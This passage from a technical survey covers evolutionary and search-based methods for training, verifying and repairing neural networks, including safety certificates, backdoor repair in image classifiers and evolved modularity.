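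This scaling limits how much a copy's behaviour changes in the unsafe states. It doesn't favour safer actions, because the noise is equally likely to push an output in either direction, so the search relies on selection to find the copies that became safer.

*Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced this kind of mutation to make evolution work on large networks. In a deep network, a small change near the input can disrupt every later layer, so adding noise of the same size to every weight tends to destroy what the parent has learned. "Safe" in the title means that a mutation preserves most of the parent's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is dangerous. Lehman and colleagues measured sensitivity on all the kinds of input the parent had encountered, whereas Marchesini and colleagues use only the unsafe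 ones.

The mutations use the gradient of the network's outputs, not of its score. The simulator and the reward therefore don't have to be differentiable, but the network does, because the program finds the sensitivities by backpropagation. The method is thus a hybrid of evolution and gradient-based techniques. Lehman and colleagues also tested a version without gradients, which picks a random direction in weight space and tries different step lengths on recorded inputs until the outputs have changed by a chosen amount. This version can shrink a mutation as a whole but can't reduce the change to a single sensitive weight. The gradient version did better, especially on large recurrent networks.

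### Estimating violations from samples

Marchesini and colleagues found formal verification too slow to repeat throughout training, so they used an estimate instead. Their method runs the network on sampled inputs and treats the lowest and highest outputs it observes as the bounds. It was more than 73 times as fast as the formal verifier Neurify, and with 60 samples its estimated violation rate was within 0.5% of Neurify's. On one task, training with the estimate took a couple of hours, and they calculated that training with Neurify would take more than 48.

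These bounds are not sound because a range taken from samples, unlike interval bounds, may be too narrow. The method therefore proves nothing during training. A test of sixty random inputs would miss controller B's violations about 30% of the time and would then give B a perfect score. The same test would almost never miss A's violations, so it can still rank the two controllers correctly. An engineer who needs a guarantee has to run a sound verifier on the finished network.

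The researchers tested the method with ten random seeds on six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which robots must avoid hazards. They wrote three rules, such as "if a hazard is too close in front, turn or move backward", which covered 98.7% of the unsafe states that the robots visited. They left out the verification step for one robot, Doggo, because they could not easily write suitable rules for it.

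The experiments compared Safety-Oriented Search with ordinary PPO and with three forms of constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while trying to keep a safety cost below a limit. For a fair comparison, the limit was set to the cost that Safety-Oriented Search had reached.

| Method | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | High | High |
| Lagrangian PPO | Very low | Usually close to the limit |
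| CPO and IPO | Moderate | Often above the limit |
| Safety-Oriented Search with PPO | Similar to PPO | Similar to Lagrangian PPO |

Lagrangian PPO often learned to avoid collisions by standing still or moving in circles. Safety-Oriented Search added about 4% to PPO's training time, but this figure understates the extra computation because the copies ran in parallel.

Further tests on one task suggest that the mutations contributed more than the verification step. Choosing the copy with the lowest measured cost, without estimating violations, still beat the other methods, although the full version improved earlier in training. When the mutations used plain noise, or sensitivities measured on arbitrary states, the method did worse than PPO alone. Marchesini and colleagues argue that their method should at worst match PPO, since it keeps the original network when no copy is better. The plain-noise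 result shows that this protection can fail, perhaps because a few trials are not enough to tell which copy is better.

### Alternating a search with a solver

A search can end in a proof if it looks for a controller and a certificate together. A certificate is a function V of the machine's state, such as its position and speed, that shows the machine will stay safe and reach its goal. Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, use certificates that, for a machine that moves continuously, must meet three conditions:

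- V is zero or less in every starting state.
- V is above zero everywhere on the border of the safe region.
- Wherever V is zero or less and the machine is outside the goal, V falls at no less than some fixed rate.

The machine can't reach the border, because V would have to rise above zero first. It also can't stay outside the goal forever, because V would then fall without limit, which a continuous function can't do on a closed, bounded region.

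For example, suppose a machine has position x and its controller sets its velocity to −x. The machine starts with x between −0.5 and 0.5, must stay between −1 and 1, and has to get within 0.1 of zero. The function V = x² − 0.5 is a valid certificate because it is at most −0.25 at the start, equals 0.5 on the border, and has a rate of change of −2x², which is −0.02 or lower everywhere outside the goal.

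Verdier and Mazo find the two formulas by genetic programming, which evolves formulas by changing and swapping their parts. They tune the constants with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. The fitness function first measures how badly a candidate breaks the conditions at a finite set of test states. A candidate that meets the conditions at all of these states goes to dReal, a solver that tries to prove the conditions for every state. If the proof fails, dReal returns states where a condition is false or nearly false, and the program adds them to the test states. The search stops when dReal has proved every condition.

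This loop is called counterexample-guided synthesis. The test states give failing candidates a graded score, which the verifier's pass-or-fail result does not. The method resembles Hillis's use of evolving tests for sorting networks, except that the solver can also prove that no failing input remains.

With the form of both formulas fixed in advance, the search succeeded on five simple systems, taking an average of 4 to 34 seconds on each. When the controller could react only at set intervals, the search failed on two of the five. dReal reached its 20-second limit for every candidate on one, and 200 rounds produced no solution on the other. When the search also had to find the form of the formulas, it was less reliable, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs on a voltage converter and 7 of 10 on a standard steering problem. Of the seven steering controllers it found, one was a polynomial and six had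 a sudden switch. None was linear, although the search could have chosen a linear controller.

The resulting proof covers every starting state in the stated region and any disturbance the equations include. It applies to a real machine only as far as the equations describe that machine correctly. A failed search does not show whether a safe controller exists.

Gradient training can use the same loop with neural networks. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trains a neural controller and a neural certificate together until their loss is zero. Marabou, a sound and complete verifier, then looks for counterexamples. Training resumes with points near each counterexample added to the data, and the loop repeats until Marabou finds none. The overview *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes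 the loss as a simple penalty for violating the certificate's conditions. That penalty has a gradient even though Marabou's result doesn't, so using a verifier in the loop is not enough reason to give up gradients. Genetic programming has a clearer advantage when the engineer wants a compact formula and doesn't know what form it should take.

### Proof-carrying evolution

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) makes proof checking part of selection. In one of its problems, a spacecraft has to dock without exceeding a speed limit. Each candidate contains the numbers that define a simple linear controller and its certificate. The program checks the certificate using exact fractions, which takes milliseconds, and ranks candidates whose certificates pass above the rest.

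A certificate in this method also provides a graded score, ρ. It proves that V falls to at most ρ times its previous value at each one-second step, so after n steps V is at most ρⁿ times its starting value. If docking is complete once V has fallen to a ten-thousandth of its starting value, ρ = 0.80 guarantees docking within 42 seconds and ρ = 0.79 within 40. The search can therefore keep improving the guarantee after it finds a valid proof.

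In a controlled experiment, researchers ran two versions of a search for docking controllers, with the same mutations and the same ranking by simulated cost. One version reserved half the survivors' places for certified candidates. Every run of that version produced new certified designs, while no run of the other did. The researchers then looked for new certificates for the 9,399 controllers from the unverified search and found them for only two. Most of these controllers evidently could no longer be certified, so leaving certification until the end would not have worked.

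In the main experiments, language models proposed some of the candidates and random mutation produced the rest. Over 20 runs, the median guaranteed docking time was 38 seconds with GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.5 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 52 for a standard classical method. A classical optimiser that also chose its certificates to shorten the guaranteed time reached 40 seconds, so the models' advantage came largely from better certificates. On a harder problem, controlling a spacecraft's orientation, every search method had a worse median result than a hand-tuned controller.

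The best designs also have proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In a problem where one spacecraft pursues another, the proof covers every strategy the target could follow within its thrust limit, which no number of simulations could do. The proof still depends on the model of motion. Changing how the model divides motion into time steps changed the ranking of the best pursuit controllers.

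Fast, exact checks are possible here because the controllers are simple. The orientation controller and its certificate have only 15 adjustable numbers in total. A neural network with thousands of weights would need a much slower verifier.

### A guarantee for new environments

A controller that steers by camera is harder to verify, because nobody can write down the set of all images a camera might capture in a forest. Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, use a statistical guarantee instead. They assume the training environments and all future ones are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1.

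Their guarantee is a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a probability distribution P over networks. In each new environment, the machine picks a network at random according to P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments,

expected cost ≤ average training cost + √R, where R = [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N.

The prior P₀ is a distribution over networks that is fixed without using those N environments. The KL divergence measures how far P is from P₀, so the bound penalises fitting the training environments too closely.

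With N = 4,000 and δ = 0.01, √R is 3.4 percentage points if P equals P₀. Suppose P₀ gives equal probability to 50 networks. If P puts all its probability on the best one, the divergence is ln 50, or 3.9, and √R rises to 4.1 points. This improves the bound only if it lowers the average training cost by more than about 0.65 points.

Veer and Majumdar use an evolution strategy (ES) to find a good prior because the simulator's physics engine does not provide gradients and ES already works with a distribution over weights. They train the distribution's mean and spread on a separate set of environments, then draw networks from it and run each one on the N new environments. Convex optimisation, rather than ES, then efficiently finds the probabilities for these networks that minimise the bound.

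The method was tested on a simulated drone that uses depth images to fly between obstacles, and on a four-legged robot that crosses rough ground. For the costs below, the bound uses 4,000 environments and holds with 99% confidence.

| Robot | Guaranteed average cost | Estimated true cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | At most 21.55% | 18.43% |
| Four-legged robot | At most 20.73% | 17.81% |

The bounds are close to the measured costs, which is impressive for neural networks that process images. However, they limit only the average cost and do not rule out any particular failure. The drone's cost is the share of its 12-second flight that remains when it crashes. A drone that crashed four-fifths of the way through every flight would have an average cost of 20% and would meet the guarantee without ever finishing a course. The bounds also do not cover conditions missing from the training distribution,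 and Veer and Majumdar give gusts of wind as an example.

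## Can search repair a network after training?

Search can remove a known fault from a trained network by changing a small number of weights. The fault might be a common confusion, such as classifying cats as dogs, or a hidden trigger that an attacker planted during training. The repair is meant to leave the network's other behaviour unchanged, but it often causes some new errors.

Most repair methods first use fault localisation to select the weights most likely to be responsible for the fault, then search for better values for those weights and leave the others unchanged. Without localisation, the search would have to cover millions of weights, whereas a population of about 100 can handle ten or twenty.

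### Arachne

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced an early method of this kind, called Arachne. It starts with a few misclassified inputs and 200 correctly classified ones, and considers only the weights that feed the final layer. Arachne measures two things for each weight:

- the gradient of the loss on the misclassified inputs, which shows how strongly the weight affects the error
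- the forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the signal it receives, and shows how much it contributes to the output

It keeps the weights on the Pareto front of these two measures, dropping any weight that scores worse than another on both. In the experiments, it usually kept about five weights.

Particle swarm optimisation then searches for new values, with 100 candidates and up to 100 rounds. The fitness function is

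(P + 1)/(L₋ + 1) + (K + 1)/(L₊ + 1).

P is the number of misclassified inputs that the candidate corrects, and K is the number of correctly classified inputs that it keeps correct. L₋ and L₊ are the candidate's losses on the misclassified and correctly classified inputs, respectively. These losses let the search compare candidates even when no classification has changed.

With 200 correct inputs, the second term can outweigh the first. If all 200 stay correct and L₊ falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the score rises by 3.4. Correcting three of five errors while L₋ falls from 2 to 0.5 raises it by only 2.3. A candidate that only makes the network more confident in answers that were already right can therefore score higher than one that corrects errors.

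Sohn and colleagues first tested Arachne on networks whose training they had stopped early. It corrected a single randomly chosen error in 20% of runs on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), 63% on GTSRB (German traffic signs) and 37% on CIFAR-10. When they gave the search randomly chosen weights from the same layer instead of those selected by Arachne's localisation step, it never succeeded.

For the second most common CIFAR-10 error, gradient retraining corrected 75% of the given examples, while Arachne corrected 44% using the same inputs. However, 80% of the Arachne runs corrected at least one example without breaking any of the 200 correct answers, compared with 20% of the retraining runs.

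Sohn, Kang and Yoo later revised the method in *Arachne* (2019) to use differential evolution, which creates a candidate by adding the scaled difference between two candidates to a third. Localisation now also covers earlier layers and favours weights that matter more for the errors than for correct answers. The new fitness function gives every correct answer a score of 1 and every wrong one 1/(loss + 1), so extra confidence in a correct answer no longer raises the score. A factor α sets how much the originally misclassified inputs count.

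Across 15 combinations of network and error type, the revised version corrected 61.3% of the targeted errors on images the search had not used. Apricot, a repair method based on retraining, corrected 10.2%.

### The errors a repair creates

Much of this gain comes from moving the boundary between two classes. When Sohn and colleagues targeted cats classified as dogs on CIFAR-10 with α = 10, accuracy on cats rose by 40 percentage points, but accuracy on dogs fell by 37. With α = 1, both changes were much smaller. This trade is worthwhile if one error, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign, is far more dangerous than its opposite, but it does not make the network better at telling the two classes apart.

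Breaking even a small share of correct answers can cancel out a repair, because a good network has far more correct answers than errors. In another CIFAR-10 test, the revised Arachne corrected 10.8% of a random mix of errors but broke 3.1% of the correct answers, which left the network with about 14 more errors on 10,000 test images.

Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NEURECOVER*, reimplemented the original Arachne and found much more damage. In the worst case, on the image classifier VGG19, Arachne made 39.7% of the previously correct answers wrong, and accuracy fell from 55.9% to 42.3%. The original code was not public, so differences between the implementations may explain some of the extra damage.

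Their own method, NeuRecover, uses a copy of the network saved one pass through the data before the end of training. It looks for weights that changed a lot in the last pass and that affect inputs the network used to classify correctly but now gets wrong. It avoids weights that affect newly corrected inputs. These are the results for cats classified as dogs, using VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights:

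| Method | Targeted errors corrected | Correct answers broken | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 4.6% | 0.5% | +0.3 |
| Arachne | 33.2% | 3.7% | −1.0 |
| Retraining | 17.3% | 4.9% | +1.2 |

Retraining here means training again from the start with the misclassified images added. When any corrected error counted, not only errors of the targeted type, retraining usually corrected more errors than either search method and gave higher accuracy. Search is therefore most useful when an engineer needs to fix one kind of error and cannot recheck everything else.

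### SHARPEN

Sun, Chen and colleagues introduced SHARPEN in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (April 2026). They tested it on three kinds of fault: backdoors, weakness to adversarial inputs, and unfairness. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding images with a hidden trigger to the training data, so that the network assigns any image with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. They measured unfairness as the difference between a network's predictions for two groups of people.

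SHARPEN uses Shapley values to locate neurons. These values divide an output among the units that produced it. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it joins, taken over every possible joining order. Suppose the output is 0 with neither of two units active, 2 with only A, 4 with only B and 10 with both. A adds 2 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its value is 4. B adds 4 or 8, so its value is 6.

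An exact calculation is infeasible for a large network, so SHARPEN uses an approximation called Deep SHAP. Deep SHAP compares each unit's activation with a reference and passes the contributions backward through the layers. This requires access to the network's internal values but not the gradient of a loss.

For a backdoor, SHARPEN gives the same triggered image to the faulty network and a clean copy. It ranks the layers by how much their Shapley values differ between the two, then selects the neurons with the largest differences in the highest-ranked layers. In a test on VGG13, a 13-layer variant of VGG16, selecting 20 neurons worked best.

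The search then minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

- how badly the network still has the fault
- any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs
- the gap between the activations on faulty inputs and those on ordinary ones
- the size of the change to the weights

### How CMA-ES learns which weights to change together

SHARPEN uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which Verdier and Mazo also used to tune their controllers. CMA-ES draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution with a centre, an overall step size and a covariance matrix. The matrix has an entry for each weight that sets how widely it varies, and an entry for each pair of weights that sets how they vary together. After each round, CMA-ES ranks the candidates, moves the centre toward the best ones and adjusts the matrix to make steps like theirs more likely.

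For example, suppose a repair must increase a − b, where a and b are two weights, but accuracy falls if a + b changes. The search begins by varying a and b independently. The two best candidates change them by (1, −0.8) and (0.6, −1), measured in step sizes. The average product of these changes is −0.7, so the pair's entry in the covariance matrix becomes negative. If the new steps count for 30% of the updated matrix, the correlation between a and b goes from 0 to −0.23. In the next round, candidates that raise a will more often lower b, and further successes with such changes strengthen the correlation.

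The simple evolution strategy that Qiu and colleagues used on language models cannot learn such a link between weights, because it always adds independent noise to each one. But the covariance matrix in full CMA-ES has 210 distinct entries for 20 weights and about 500 billion for a million, so the method is practical only after localisation has reduced the number of weights to search.

### SHARPEN's results

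This table compares SHARPEN with the strongest baseline for each network. CARE, an earlier method, locates neurons by causal analysis and repairs them with particle swarm optimisation. APRNN uses linear programming, and IDNN freezes the outputs of selected neurons. All figures are relative changes in percent, and the first in each cell is the change in the fault.

| Fault | Network | SHARPEN: fault, accuracy | Baseline: fault, accuracy |
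|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, average of 3 attacks | VGG13 | −98.7, −1.0 | APRNN: −96.9, −3.8 |
| | ResNet18 | −99.97, +4.7 | CARE: −94.4, −4.3 |
| | VGG16 | −91.9, −5.3 | APRNN: −83.6, −0.5 |
| Adversarial inputs | VGG13 | −95.0, −0.7 | CARE: −90.1, −2.1 |
| | ResNet18 | −99.8, −0.4 | CARE: −96.2, −2.0 |
| Unfairness, average of 5 tests | 4 and 6 layers | −78.1, −1.8 | IDNN: −68.4, −4.0 |

For backdoors in ResNet18, the paper ranks another method, INNER, above CARE. However, it reports that in one test INNER raised a network's accuracy by 19.86% from 86.89%, which is impossible because the result would exceed 100%. The paper's claim to beat the best backdoor baseline by up to 10.56 points depends on that 19.86% figure.

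SHARPEN's advantage is least clear on VGG16. The paper's overall score subtracts the accuracy lost from the reduction in the fault, weighting the two equally. Against BadNets, an attack that uses a visible patch as its trigger, SHARPEN cut the attack's success rate by 99.8% but lost 11.3% of the accuracy. APRNN cut the success rate by 88.2% and lost 0.1% of the accuracy. Their overall scores are almost equal, but many engineers would prefer one result to the other.

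SHARPEN took about three minutes on VGG16, while CARE took 11 hours and left the backdoors almost intact. IR, which repairs neurons by gradient descent, took 12 seconds on VGG13, compared with 32 for SHARPEN, but was slower than SHARPEN on VGG16.

The best evidence for SHARPEN is a test of how it chooses which neurons to repair. On VGG13, repairing the neurons it chose reduced the success of the BadNets backdoor attack by 99.1%, while repairing the same number of random neurons reduced it by 0.5%. The choice of search method mattered much less. When Sun and colleagues replaced CMA-ES with another gradient-free optimiser in the fairness tests, unfairness fell by 87.4% instead of 78.1%, and accuracy fell slightly more. They did not run gradient descent on the neurons SHARPEN selected, so the experiments do not show that the repair step needs gradient-free search.

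### Known triggers and old attacks

SHARPEN's backdoor repair needs a clean copy of the network. In the experiments, the clean copy was the network just before its ten final rounds of training, which used data that included triggered images. Someone who bought or downloaded a network may not have a clean copy. Anyone who has one could often use it instead of repairing the faulty network.

The repair also needs examples of the trigger. The researchers used 1,000 test images for the repair and measured success on the remaining images with the same trigger. This shows that the repair works on new images, but not that it would remove a second, undiscovered trigger.

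The adversarial test is narrower still. The researchers attacked the original network with FGSM, a fast attack that takes a single gradient step, and collected the inputs that fooled it. They used some of these for the repair and the rest for the test. They did not attack the repaired network again, although changing the weights also changes which inputs can fool it. The attack's success rate also counts only inputs that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class, so if an attack was meant to make it classify a cat as an aeroplane and the repaired network answers "dog", the repair counts as a success. These results show that known attacks stopped working, which is weaker than showing that the network is robust.

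### Repair by linear programming

Some methods replace the search with a solver that guarantees the result. A network's outputs are linear in the weights of its last layer, so a requirement such as "the score for cat must exceed the score for dog" becomes a linear inequality. A linear programme can then find the smallest change to those weights that satisfies a list of such inequalities.

For example, suppose the second-to-last layer produces the values (2, 1) for a cat and (1, 3) for a dog. The network multiplies these by weights of 0.2 and −0.6 and answers "cat" if the sum is positive. The dog scores −1.6 and is classified correctly, but the cat scores −0.2 and is mistaken for a dog. If the cat must score at least 0.1 and the dog at most −0.1, the smallest change is to raise the first weight by 0.15. The cat then scores 0.1 and the dog −1.45.

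Earlier layers are harder to repair because changing their weights can switch ReLUs on or off. PRDNN, one of the linear programming methods that Sun and colleagues discuss, avoids this by using two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and determines which ReLUs are active, while the other uses the changed weights to compute the values. The output is then linear in the weights of any single layer.

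The guarantee covers only the listed inputs or regions. In Sun and colleagues' tests, APRNN ran on VGG16, which has about 138 million weights in its standard form, but the repaired network still misclassified some test images containing the trigger. They also note that methods with guarantees often scale poorly to large networks and may work only with certain activation functions.

### Repairing a controller and its certificate

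A controller's mistake may come several steps before the crash. Suppose a car is 9 metres from a wall and moves 4 metres per step. Each time the controller brakes, the car's speed drops by 1 metre per step before the car moves. If the controller never brakes, the car is 5 metres from the wall after one step and 1 metre away after two, and then it crashes. Starting to brake at 5 metres is already too late, but starting at 9 metres stops the car 3 metres from the wall.

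Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, describe a method that works backward in this way. ReachECO, published in November 2026, repairs controllers made of lookup tables, which divide the possible states into cells and assign one action to each cell. Gradient descent trains these controllers, but the repair uses no gradients:

1. A verifier computes boxes that contain every state the machine could reach, step by step.
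2. If a box leads to an unsafe state, the program tries other actions there. If none works, it goes back a step and tries again.
3. A constraint solver chooses one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs found so far, staying close to the original controller.
4. The verifier resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that any repaired controller ReachECO returns is safe from every starting state in the stated set, for a fixed number of steps or, in some cases, forever. They also prove that the procedure always stops, though it may stop without a repair.

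In a cruise control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers in an average of 19 seconds, given only which states count as a collision. None of the five controllers fine-tuned with gradients and the same information was safe in every test run. In another task, a simulated car had no accidents in 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier could not rule one out until ReachECO changed 39 cells. Before the repair, the car may have been at risk of a rare accident that sampling missed, or the verifier's boxes may have been too loose to prove it safe. All three tasks had few state variables, and the method does not work on ordinary neural networks with continuous outputs.

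*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) addresses what to do when a new obstacle appears after a neural controller already has a valid safety certificate. The method draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere outside it.

Inside the box, the method first leaves the controller unchanged and adjusts only the last layer of the certificate network. The certificate's conditions are linear in those weights, so a linear programme can find weights that satisfy them on a grid of states. A safety margin extends the result to the states between grid points. If the certificate's value changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, then a value of −0.03 or less at each grid point keeps it at or below zero everywhere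 in the box.

If no solution exists, the method uses the remaining violation as a loss and adjusts the controller by backpropagation. If that fails too, it retrains both networks inside the box. Finally, the method checks movement into and out of the box.

The method restored the proof for all five obstacles on each of four small control problems, but the average reward fell by 16.2%. In the three cases where full retraining succeeded, the method was 17.3 times faster on average, with speed-ups ranging from about 3 to 26. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the machine's motion. A grid becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, since 100 points per variable means 10,000 states for two variables and a trillion for six.

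The methods differ in their use of gradients, their guarantees and the networks they can handle:

| Method | Gradients | Guarantee | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | To locate weights | None | VGG19 |
| SHARPEN | No loss gradients | None | VGG16 |
| Linear programming | No gradient descent | Listed inputs or regions | VGG16, with APRNN |
| ReachECO, from Kresse and colleagues | Only in the original training | Every run from the stated starting states | Lookup-table controllers for three small tasks |
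| Certificate repair, from Lv and colleagues | If the linear programme fails | Every run from the stated starting states | Neural controllers for four small tasks |

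## Can search shape a network's internal structure?

Repair methods change a few weights and keep the network's connections. In small networks, search has also chosen the connections and favoured networks in which separate parts do separate jobs. In most of these experiments, the pressure the researchers applied, such as a penalty for each connection, explains the result better than the absence of gradients does.

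### Measuring modularity

A network is modular if its units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. The usual measure is Q. For one way of dividing the network into groups,

Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²],

where the sum runs over the groups and L is the total number of connections. For each group, l is the number of connections inside it and d is the number of connection ends attached to its units, so a connection inside the group adds two to d. The first term is the share of connections that lie inside the group, and the second is the share expected if the connection ends were paired at random. A network's modularity is the highest Q that any division gives.

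For example, a network of six units arranged as two triangles, with one connection between the triangles, has L = 7 connections. Each triangle has l = 3 and d = 7, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.36. With three connections between the triangles, L and d both become 9 and Q falls to 2 × (3/9 − 1/4) = 0.17.

### Changing the goal

Evolution on a fixed task usually produces non-modular networks, even when the task has separable parts. Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, evolved modular networks by changing the task every 20 generations. One of their tasks used a retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, where certain patterns counted as objects. The network had to report whether both sides contained an object and, after the switch, whether either side did.

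The two goals share the same subproblems, recognising an object on the left and recognising one on the right. When the goal switches, a network that solves each subproblem in its own module needs to change only the part that combines the answers. A network without separate modules has to change much more, so it takes longer to adapt after each switch.

Kashtan and Alon also evolved circuits of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. *Facilitated Variation*, a later study of such circuits, scored each candidate by the share of all input combinations it answered correctly. Circuits evolved for one fixed goal were not modular, even though the goal split cleanly into subgoals. Circuits evolved under changing goals also adapted well to new goals built from familiar subgoals.

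Varying the goals during training is an unreliable engineering tool. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail with other types of network. It is also unclear how to design training problems whose goals vary in this way.

### A cost on connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, kept the goal fixed and penalised connections instead. Their networks had to detect objects on both sides of the eight-pixel retina. In 50 runs, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible patterns that a network classified correctly. In another 50, selection also favoured a low "connection cost", the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, so one connection of length 3 counted as much as nine of length 1. This penalty affected selection only a quarter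 of the time, so that accuracy mattered more.

| After 25,000 generations | Accuracy only | Accuracy and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a perfect detector unit for each side | 0% | 39% |

To find out why the connection cost helped, Clune and colleagues searched for the most accurate network at every combination of cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks throughout this range, so selecting for accuracy alone does not favor modular ones. However, the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were all highly modular. Runs that selected only for accuracy often stayed in a high-cost, low-modularity region that did not contain the best solutions.

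The result did not depend on exactly how the cost was calculated. Counting connections gave similar results to measuring their length, and scrambling the positions of the inputs still gave a Q of 0.35. The cost also raised Q on a task without separable parts, where the network had to detect whether any four pixels were on. A high Q therefore does not show that a network's modules match the parts of its task.

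An evolutionary algorithm can use a count of connections directly, even though the count has no useful gradient. Gradient training needs a substitute, usually an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of all the weights to the loss. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), which also multiplies each weight's penalty by the length of its connection. The method places 400 hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid. The L1 penalty alone produces groups of neurons with related functions but scatters them across the grid, while the distance penalty draws them together. Gradient descent alone gets stuck in poor layouts, so BIMT adds a small non-gradient search that swaps the positions of neurons when this shortens the connections.

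### Do modular networks adapt faster?

Networks evolved with a connection cost adapt much faster when the goal changes. Clune and colleagues took networks that perfectly detected objects on both sides and changed the goal to detecting an object on either side. The median network evolved with a connection cost took 3 generations to become perfect again, compared with 65 for the median network evolved without one. When they made the opposite change, the medians were 12 and 222.5 generations.

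Modularity is only one possible reason. The networks evolved with a connection cost also had fewer units and connections, which left fewer weights to adjust. The cost still applied after the switch, so it could have helped the search directly. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that a connection cost made simulated networks modular and also hierarchical, with small modules combined into larger ones. Hierarchy also improved adaptability, even after they controlled for modularity.

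Modularity may also help networks retain old skills. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, modular networks forgot less of their earlier skills when they learned new ones. Modularity might therefore reduce the forgetting that some researchers found in language models tuned with an evolution strategy, but none of these studies tested it on networks that large.

Modules that are wired separately do not always perform different functions. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks with modules already in place and measured what each module did. The modules specialised only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and most readily when the network had very limited resources. An engineer who wants one module for each subproblem therefore has to test what the modules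 compute as well as measure Q.

A designer can also reward a chosen structure directly. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) uses such rewards to match a network's structure to its problem, or to evolve networks that divide the work in a wider range of ways. Matching the structure to the problem requires the designer to know the right division in advance.

### Fractured and unified representations

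Two networks can give the same outputs and still have very different internal structures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that people had bred on the website Picbreeder with gradient-trained networks that draw the same images.

A Picbreeder visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. The program then made the next 15 by mutating the networks that generated those parents, sometimes combining two of them. Visitors could also continue from images that others had published. The underlying algorithm, NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies), starts with very small networks and occasionally adds units and connections.

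Each network draws a single image. For each pixel, it takes the coordinates x and y and the distance from the centre, and outputs the colour. A researcher can draw the output of any hidden unit in the same way, and so see what that unit computes for every possible input.

Kumar and colleagues converted an evolved network that generates a picture of a skull into an equivalent network with ordinary layers. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and distinct units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the hidden units form irregular patchworks, and the picture becomes symmetric only at the output.

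The paper calls the disorganised kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one idea, such as the shape of half a skull, separately in several places. It is entangled because changing one feature also changes others that should be independent. In a unified factored representation, the network computes each idea once and keeps independent features separate.

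Varying a single weight in the evolved network opened and closed the skull's mouth in the picture, and varying another made the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, varying any single weight distorted the skull in ways that had no clear meaning. The contrast persisted when Kumar and colleagues moved the weights in random directions, and when they trained networks that used only ReLUs.

They suggest that the order of discovery matters. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetric images came long before anything that looked like a face. Symmetry is easy to build on because a unit that computes exp(−x²) gives 0.78 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, and every later unit that depends on x only through that value is symmetric too. Gradient descent was trained directly on the finished picture, and nothing in that objective favored finding the symmetry first.

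The evidence comes from a few pictures, and the researchers judged the organisation largely by eye. They extend the idea to language models by analogy, noting that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for the two sums. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but its behaviour alone can't show whether it had one procedure for both sums or had just learned more cases.

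### Fixed targets and missing gradients

Unlike ordinary training, Picbreeder uses no gradients, grows its networks, lets people choose the parents, and has no fixed target for the process as a whole. With so many differences, the comparison does not establish that evolution organises networks better than gradient descent does.

An earlier experiment used the same algorithm with a different target. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) gave NEAT six Picbreeder images as goals and scored each candidate by how closely its picture matched the goal. They used a population of 150 instead of 15 and ran NEAT 20 times per image, for up to 30,000 generations per run. In the table, "functions" are the network's units, and the re-evolved sizes are averages over successful runs.

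| Target | Successful runs | Functions: original, re-evolved | Connections: original, re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 6, 19.5 | 5, 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 7, 20.3 | 7, 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 10, 18 | 16, 24 |
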